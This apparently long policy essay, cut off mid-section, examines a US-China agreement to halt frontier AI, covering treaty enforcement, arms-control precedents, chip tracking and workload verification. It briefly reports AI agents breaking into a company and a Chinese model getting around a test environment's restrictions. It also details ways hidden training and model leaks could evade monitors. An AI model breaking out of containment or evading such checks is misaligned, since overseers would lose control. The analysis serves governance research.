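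A conditional treaty is also the easiest to evade when the halt is due. Until then, both countries have strong reasons to race, and the country in the lead has the most to lose by admitting that it's time to stop. Safety institutes belong to governments, so each would be under pressure to disagree with the other country's. Cotra's alarm at the July break-in and OpenAI's reassurances about its safeguards show how hard it would be to judge when to halt. A halt would also need inspectors and a register of chips from its first day. If governments start preparing those only when the institutes raise the alarm, they could easily be a year or two late. A conditional treaty is therefore much more useful if its signatories start counting chips and testing inspection methods immediately, which would make it much like the first stage of MIRI's plan.

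### The danger that enforcement leads to war

Suppose American satellites spot an undeclared data centre in western China. China says it is for weather forecasting and refuses an inspection. The United States can then either accept a risk it has called intolerable or threaten a nuclear power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would repeatedly invite crises like the Cuban missile crisis, without adequate procedures for settling disputes. If there were one such standoff a year, each with a 2% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would be 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. This growing risk is a strong argument against a halt that lasts for decades.

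MIRI's draft has the same problem. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparably dangerous to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and want governments to treat it that way. Read literally, that could justify almost any attack. To guard against this, they make force a last resort and commit members to a dispute resolution process meant to minimize "Protective Actions". They also argue that the race itself could cause a war, since a country that expected its rival's AI to neutralize its nuclear weapons might strike first.

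The AI Futures Project proposes two ways to make retaliation less violent. Each country could hold kill switches for the data centres that the other built after the deal, or each could build its new centres in third countries close to its rival. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new centres without attacking its homeland, and neither would start the new race with far more chips than it had before the deal.

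This is a clever answer to open withdrawal from the deal, but it does little about secret projects, because a government that hides a data centre will not put it in Mongolia or fit it with a rival's kill switch. The switches could also become weapons, because turning off the new centres would do enormous damage once hospitals, banks and factories relied on them. A country that feared this might act first.

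Military strikes have a mixed record against suspected weapons programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and better-hidden nuclear programme. A strike on a data centre could set back an AI project for longer because advanced chips are hard to replace, but only if the attacker knows where all the chips are.

### Where diplomacy stands

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the May summit in Beijing, the two governments set up boards to manage trade and investment. The main result on AI came in Washington in September, when they established a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to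 each other.

The two sides did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one still calls it AI.

An incident channel between the United States and China could have mattered in July if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company and Beijing had taken the break-in for an American attack. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for such a channel on November 10, along with exchanges on testing advanced models before release, but did not say whether the channel was operating yet.

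Trump went into the September summit opposed to going further. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and reports that he said this was China's position too. He took the same position at the United Nations that month, while China's deputy ambassador there, Sun Lei, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously and avoid an arms race.

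Trump's tone had changed by November. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The clearest commitment was that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. It extends a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits how capable a model can become.

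Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view will see a deal that lets China catch up as dangerous.

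Chinese regulators have warned about losing control of AI since 2024, when an official framework said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. The 2025 version added that its intelligence might leap suddenly. In July 2026, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes these steps. It also reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August, so the problem is not limited to American models.

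The starkest warning appeared on November 16 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

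The warning is one sentence in a long essay that gives much more space to deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay does not call for slowing down. It blames "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and for exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. MIRI's two-member council would look a lot like such a club, although Beijing might object less to one where it had a veto.

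Beijing also suspects that talk of danger is a way to hold China back. Chinese officials have accused Washington of following a Cold War playbook. In September an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, argued that some people in Washington use AI risk as a pretext for tighter chip controls. But it also called for a common safety framework for the two countries. American negotiators could test that offer by offering to negotiate over chip controls. So far Washington has tightened the controls while asking for cooperation, which gives the suspicion some support.

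A follow-up article, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is sensible diplomacy if there are ten years to work with, but far too slow if dangerous systems are a year or two away, because trust gained by cooperating on flood warnings won't quickly extend to inspections of data centres.

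China publicly prefers to work through the United Nations. Its Foreign Ministry said in September that no country could find effective solutions alone and that the UN should play the main role (Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026)). China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would instead use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both G20 members, so the compact could let them accept common principles without appearing to give in to each other. As proposed, it would not cap AI capabilities or slow anyone's development of AI.

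### What earlier agreements suggest

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work. Inspectors would have wide access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected both the inspections and the loss of its veto. The plan failed, and in 1949 the Soviets tested their own bomb.

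AI has the same sequencing problem, because the country that is behind has to open itself to inspection while the leader still has its advantage. The gap is smaller now, though, because China already has advanced models. Both countries could also stop on the same day, and each would keep its veto under MIRI's draft. Inspecting large data centres is also much less intrusive than what Baruch asked of Stalin.

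In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Both superpowers wanted the treaty, bomb material is hard to make, and members without weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Much of this also applies to AI, as long as frontier training needs scarce chips and the United States and China can offer other countries access to useful models.

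A halt to superintelligence development would leave less room for failure than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left and built a bomb, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A single misaligned superintelligence could be fatal. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, at least for the time being, whereas a halt would fall hardest on the countries that are ahead. Leading powers have agreed to limit themselves before. The leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

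The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons plant could pass for a vaccine factory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Many of the scientists involved believed the Americans were cheating as well.

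An AI treaty without inspections would probably have the same result, since a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre from outside. Large runs are harder to hide than germs because they need a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips. But better algorithms will reduce those needs, so each year that research continues, an agreement on AI will become harder to verify, more like the biological one.

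The New START treaty capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. It worked well for most of a decade. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. It broke down because relations between the two countries worsened, even though both still had good reason to want limits.

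A crisis over Taiwan could do the same to a deal on AI, and much faster. Nuclear arsenals take years to expand, so the world has some time to replace a lapsed treaty, but companies with idle training clusters could start a new run within days. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and chip factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips under monitoring instead, because governments would accept that more readily and people could keep using existing models. With the chips still in place, there would be much less warning before a country could resume training.

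Good verification was not enough to preserve the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb from a few months to about a year, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. But Trump, who became US president after the deal was signed, disliked it and withdrew in May 2018, little more than two years after its limits took effect. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond those limits.

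Beijing has to expect that the United States could abandon any agreement Trump or his successor signs, as it did the Iran deal. The president could leave that deal on his own because it was not a ratified treaty. Ratification would show broader support, since it needs two-thirds of the Senate, but American presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties too. An agreement is more likely to last if both countries would still want to keep it after a change of leadership. Plan A tries to achieve this by giving each side more to lose from a renewed race.

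**The Montreal Protocol**, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful of the six. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were already being developed. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air. China then stepped up enforcement, and the emissions fell.

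An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments, and the chip industry is at least as concentrated as the CFC industry was. But a company that gave up one refrigerant could sell another, whereas selling existing models and specialized AI would replace only part of what companies hope to earn from superintelligence. Illegal training also leaves no trace in the air that any country could measure for itself, as banned refrigerants do.

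Kokotajlo prefers another comparison, the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and Soviet agents spied on the American bomb project throughout, yet their staffs worked together constantly on supplies and plans. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing in daily contact, adjusting the arrangement as AI changes. This suits AI because it changes faster than treaties do. But the allies had already seen what Germany could do, and neither the American nor the Chinese government yet treats superintelligence as that kind of threat.

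## Finding existing chips and controlling new ones

Neither the United States nor China could trust a deal on AI without knowing roughly how many AI chips the other has and where they are. As Barnett points out, new chips are much easier to track than existing ones because only a few factories make them. Chips already sold have spread around the world, and some have changed hands more than once.

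### From mirrors to data centres

American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most AI chips. A factory prints the design onto a disc of very pure silicon, layer by layer, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Glass lenses absorb this light, so the printing machine directs it with extremely smooth mirrors. Another plant mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Server makers build the packaged chips into racks, and cloud companies install the racks in data centres.

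A handful of companies control the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Two sources name most of them: *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an AI agreement, and *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
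| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

EUV machines would be hard to smuggle. Each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. PauseAI adds that the machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan, and concludes that part of a pause button already exists.

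Using those switches would also stop production of processors for phones and laptops, and would not affect AI chips already in use. Memory and packaging are better targets, because AI chips depend on them far more than ordinary electronics do. No other company does advanced packaging on a scale comparable to TSMC's. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could monitor all these plants, or halt them in the worst case, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips.

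### China's growing chip industry

China is trying to do every step of chipmaking domestically, and the more it succeeds, the less other countries could do to stop it. It has chip designers such as Huawei and a large chipmaker, SMIC. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian says that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. China also controls some supplies that everyone else needs, including most of the world's refined rare earths.

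Chinese chip production is still small. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* put Huawei's expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips, shared among all of China's AI companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. By comparison, the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

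A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei more than a shortage of processors does, but the memory shortage should ease as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands in 2027 and 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused.

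For the next few years, the United States and its allies could greatly slow China's chip supply without its consent. After that, any limit on new chips would require inspectors in Chinese factories. American export controls delay China now, but they also give it a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless.

### How many chips there are

By January 2026, companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. A newer chip that does 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later found that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate has continued, the world had about 36 million H100-equivalents in early December 2026, and about 60% of that capacity was less than a year old.

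Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the Chinese stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is reasonably consistent with that 10% share. But 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's computing power, rather than the roughly seven times these shares imply. The sources may differ partly because they count different things, since Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Negotiators would need better numbers before agreeing on cuts.

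Most AI computing capacity is in very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts of power, as much as 1.5 million American homes.

### Tracing the chips already sold

Investigators would probably start with sales records. Nvidia knows whom it sold to, TSMC knows how many processors it made, and the buyers file tax returns. Fithian points out that a business with $10 million worth of computers will almost always report them, because otherwise it loses a large tax deduction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they use, so the records would lead mostly to cloud companies.

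Governments could also require owners to register their chips. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to critics who called this an Orwellian surveillance state by noting that the United States already regulates Xanax and Adderall similarly. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year.

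The comparison fairly answers the charge of dystopia, at least while the rules cover only businesses. It is less encouraging about enforcement, since many people obtain both drugs illegally. A few thousand missing chips might also threaten the whole system, unlike a few stolen pills.

Power use reveals large sites. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, as much as 11,000 American homes, along with cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory, and one with 100 needs about as much as a large supermarket. This is much of the reason Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be so hard to find. Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes every site a little easier to hide.

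For smaller sites, governments would depend more on informers, intercepted messages and surprise inspections. A hidden project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it.

Model weights can also contain clues about the chips a developer used. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* describes how the research group Unemployment Labs examined models that Chinese companies had published. Training starts from random numbers that differ slightly depending on the chip that generates them, and traces of those differences remain in the trained model. The group tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it got every one right. It then found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China, in six models from four Chinese companies. Five of the training runs together would have needed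 about 12,000 of these chips. The method identifies the chips that generated the starting numbers, but it can't show where those chips were or which chips did the rest of the training. It would also fail against a secret project, which would have no reason to publish its weights.

### The 98.5% estimate

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in giant data centres that are almost impossible to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to the rest. According to the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large, declarable data centres. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how concentrated the chips are, and much less on investigators' ability to find the rest.

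*Additional research for Plan A* says the Project's team members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about the modelling.

Smuggling gives a more direct test, and the results are worrying. Epoch estimates that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 in shipments that concealed their destination, Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. If these chips were on average as powerful as an H100, they would make up about 70% of the AI computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced restricted chips that probably reached Chinese users through universities, Southeast Asian middlemen and a large importer with complicated ownership, so sellers' records for chips like these list the wrong buyer.

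Analysts found the smuggled flow in trade and company records, so inspectors might at least know how many chips were missing. Many of the chips are probably in large data centres that Beijing could identify quickly if it wanted to. But a treaty has to work even if Beijing wants to cheat. If it left 5% of the smuggled chips undeclared, it would have 100,000 hidden chips, more than twice as many as if it hid 1.5% of its total stock. The 98.5% figure seems reasonable for the United States, where companies keep good records and their investors demand them, but it looks optimistic for China until someone has carried out a trial count there.

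### What the missing 1.5% could do

The Project calculates that the missing chips would need more than a decade to yield a decisive advantage, but that depends first on what total the 1.5% is a share of. An H100 does about 1.26 × 10²² useful operations in a year. The table assumes that superintelligence needs a training run 100 times as effective as the largest one with a published compute estimate, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It shows how long it would take, at two rates of algorithmic progress, before the hidden chips could complete such a run in a year. The run itself would add another year.

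| 1.5% of | Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Wait with 1.5-fold yearly progress | Wait with 3-fold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock (2.8 million) | 42,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11 years | 4 years |
| World stock, January 2026 (15 million) | 225,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 7 years | 2.6 years |
| World stock, December 2026 (36 million) | 540,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 years | 1.8 years |

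A decade is about right if one country hides 1.5% of a stock the size of China's and its secret researchers progress slowly, but far too long in the other cases. With 225,000 H100-equivalents, a secret project could probably train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in well under a year. Fithian estimates that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months.

An isolated team would probably progress slowly, because the chips it uses for training can't be used for experiments at the same time. But a secret team could copy the methods that Plan A would make public and use existing models to do research. *AI breakout time* argues that the more capable those models are when a pause begins, the less time a cheater needs to make a dangerous advance.

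Some of this is unfair to the Project, whose claim is about a race between a secret project and much larger open ones. In its scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide in early 2029. The open projects keep improving until the mid-2030s, so the secret project, with a four-hundredth of their hardware, falls further behind each year. This argument holds for Plan A in its early years, but not for a strict halt like MIRI's, in which nobody is allowed to stay ahead of the secret project.

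Hiding the chips would also be harder than owning them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 225,000 H100s would draw about 315 megawatts. To avoid notice, a government might split them among 225 sites of 1,000 chips, but training one model across that many sites would be difficult. More sites would mean more staff who could reveal the project, and worn-out chips would be hard to replace.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a country could secretly develop better methods on hidden chips, then do the heavy training on its monitored clusters. Inspectors should notice the training, but by then the country might need only weeks to finish. America's chips, about 26 million H100-equivalents, could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 55 days if they could all work on one run. China's would need about 17 months. Declared chips are therefore a larger danger than hidden ones if a deal collapses,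 and they heavily favour the United States.

That danger grows if factories keep making chips during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause like Plan A's, in which a secret advance could pass the frozen frontier sooner as each side's stock of chips grows. Even if monitoring cost half the model's baseline, cooperation would remain worthwhile for only about 32 of the planned 60 months. If it cost twice the baseline, cooperation would never start.

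### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed replacing the declared chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As these became available, owners would retire the old stock. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

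Running a model only requires data to pass through the network in one direction. Training also requires the chip to work backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjust billions of parameters. An inference-only chip would make those extra operations impractically slow. It could also block any model that had not passed a safety review.

The most extreme version builds one approved model into the silicon, so that nobody can change its parameters. The company Taalas already makes such chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that they produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary AI chip. Few customers want them today, because better models soon make them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that drawback, and users might get faster and cheaper AI than they have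 now.

Once completed, a hardwired pause would give other countries much more warning than monitoring alone if a government abandoned the deal. Under most plans, that government could order its data centres to start training the next day, but under a hardwired pause it would first have to make or recover hundreds of thousands of training chips. Eichengreen and colleagues would still allow training chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

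Until the old stock is gone, however, the pause depends on the same inspections as any other plan. In the English version of their article in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might not hold without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. They also say governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The same factories can make both kinds of chip, so inspectors would need to check designs as well as count chips. They would also need to keep looking for ways to train models on inference-only chips, because nobody has tested such a restriction against a government with years to break it.

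A harder problem is that inference-only chips could still do AI research. Holliday says they would prevent AI from training new models to improve itself. But agents running on them could look for better algorithms, write code and produce training data, and someone could use all of these to train models on a small hidden cluster of older chips. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is also inference, because it consists of a model attempting tasks. Restricting the chips to approved models would help only if those models were poor at AI research or refused to do it, and would mean withdrawing some of the most useful models from sale.

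The paper lists other weaknesses in the deal. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may not have the patience to keep it going, and today's leading developers could become protected monopolies, since nobody would be allowed to train a competing model. A government could regulate their prices, as it does with electricity companies.

### Who would write off the old chips

The capacity in use in December 2026 would cost about $1.1 trillion to buy new at the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000. The owners paid less than that for many of the chips because newer designs give more capacity per dollar, but they also paid for buildings and power connections. The cloud companies that own the chips would bear much of the loss.

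The cost of retiring existing chips depends mostly on how quickly owners have to do it. If they had to scrap everything at once, they would lose most of what they had spent, because most of the capacity is new. If they had five years, many of the chips would be near the end of their working lives anyway. Even then the loss might not be small, since *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that older chips stay useful and lose value slowly. A slow retirement is cheaper, but the chips needed to restart the race would remain available during those five years.

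Companies have committed to far more chips than they already use. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Suppliers could convert some of those orders to inference-only chips, but a company that wanted to train its next model would not get what it paid for. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that shares in Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6% in a day when Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September. One analyst in the article expected little lasting damage to growth, since existing models would still serve customers. These reactions were to talk of slower training, though, not to a ban on the chipmakers' main product.

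Chipmakers and cloud companies are unlikely to accept this voluntarily. A government could buy the old chips, let companies deduct the loss from their taxes, or guarantee orders for the replacements. A buyout of several hundred billion dollars would be enormous, but the United States could afford it, since its federal government spends about $7 trillion a year.

Compared with China, the United States would retire about seven times as much capacity, and it would lose its ability to restart faster. China would have to stop building the independent chip industry it has pursued for years, and might then depend on Taiwanese factories and American designs for its inference chips. China therefore has good reason to want American training chips retired early, while the United States has good reason to keep them until inspectors have been inside Huawei's and SMIC's plants. The two governments could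 settle this by retiring chips in stages, with each American reduction tied to a completed round of inspections in China.

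## Checking that training and research limits are kept

Once inspectors know where a country's chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a model or only running one and, if training, how large the run is. They also have to look for forbidden research by people or AI agents, which may leave almost no trace on the chips.

Training and inference are hard to tell apart because both consist mostly of the same simple arithmetic. One way around this is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator declares how its chips spent their time and inspectors check enough of the declaration to show that the remaining time is too short for a violation. MIRI's limits would make this very demanding. A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days a year, and a run at the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 29,000 chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for more than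 99% of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has the easier target of catching violations that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

The table lists the main methods, starting with those closest to use. The build times come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

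| Method | What it can show | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are, how they are connected, and whether they are off | Few, unless inspectors read the code | Ready now |
| Limits on connections | That groups of chips are not training one model together | Almost none | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Records and recomputation | What work the chips did, and how much | Code and model weights, inside a secure cluster | Parts tested; secure clusters not yet built |
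| Guard device beside each chip | What the chip is running, and how much | Few, if the device is secure | Under two years to design and test |
| Guard built into the chip | The same | The same | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread |

### Inspectors and connection limits

Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that machines stay switched off, but they can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it. They could find out by reading the code it runs, which requires hardly any new technology. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may come to guard this code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

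Limits on connections avoid that problem. An operator would divide its data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the calculated corrections to its parameters, but a pod used only to answer questions has to send out little more than text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients per step. A pod that generates 250,000 tokens a second sends out about one megabyte of text per second. Over a connection just fast enough for that text, a single exchange of gradients would take more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

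Inspectors can check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the limits would block some permitted uses, such as generating video, and would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Start-ups have already pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

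A pod can also train a model by itself. At the speeds used earlier, 128 H100s would reach MIRI's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in 23 days and the ban threshold in about seven and a half months. Connection limits could therefore prevent a frontier-scale run, but they could not enforce MIRI's much lower limits unless the pods were smaller. Smaller pods could not run the largest models.

As a last resort, governments can turn the chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as reliable even when monitoring leaves doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey of the field, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen. That may be too pessimistic about chatbots, which could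 run in pods. But the promise that people could keep using existing models during a halt depends on tools that are mostly unfinished.

### Records, recomputation and sensors

An operator can keep a log of every job, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen entries in a secure cluster that both countries trust. The cluster reports only whether the results match, so the inspectors never see the model.

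Sampling reduces the number of records inspectors have to check. If an operator falsifies a fraction f of its records, k random checks will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives the example of an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. Inspectors would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching it, no matter how many records there are.

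Identical jobs can give slightly different results on different machines, which complicates the comparison. *DiFR* (2025) found that inspectors can still detect subtle discrepancies by replaying a model's answers with the same random numbers the operator used. The secure cluster is a bigger obstacle. Baker and colleagues list it among the things still to be built, and it would have to satisfy two governments that expect each other to spy.

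Recomputation does not reveal jobs that the operator left out of the log. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to make such jobs less useful. It would sit on every cable into and out of the data centre and compute hashes of the traffic, short codes that change if the data is altered. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the data behind any of them. The operator could watch the same line to check that nothing else reached the inspectors.

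The device is still only a design, though the team expects a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not stop the work. Some results could still leak through small variations in a model's answers that cannot be checked. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

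Power sensors could reveal undeclared work as it happens. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already report, which is cheaper, but a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Detectors that learn from examples of cheating can also do badly against methods that were not in those examples.

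*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned the pattern of one chip's supply current during permitted work and flagged anything else. It was trained without examples of cheating. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if an operator corrupts the original recording of permitted work, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

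The test used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and did not include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so it may be harder to identify with sensors, which would make MIRI's cap on post-training especially hard to check.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place, because the energy needed for each operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose further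 restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

Combining the methods therefore helps a great deal, but 5.9% of a site with 10,000 H100s is still equivalent to 590 hidden chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven weeks. These methods look much better suited to catching a frontier-scale run than to enforcing MIRI's threshold.

### Devices that guard the chip

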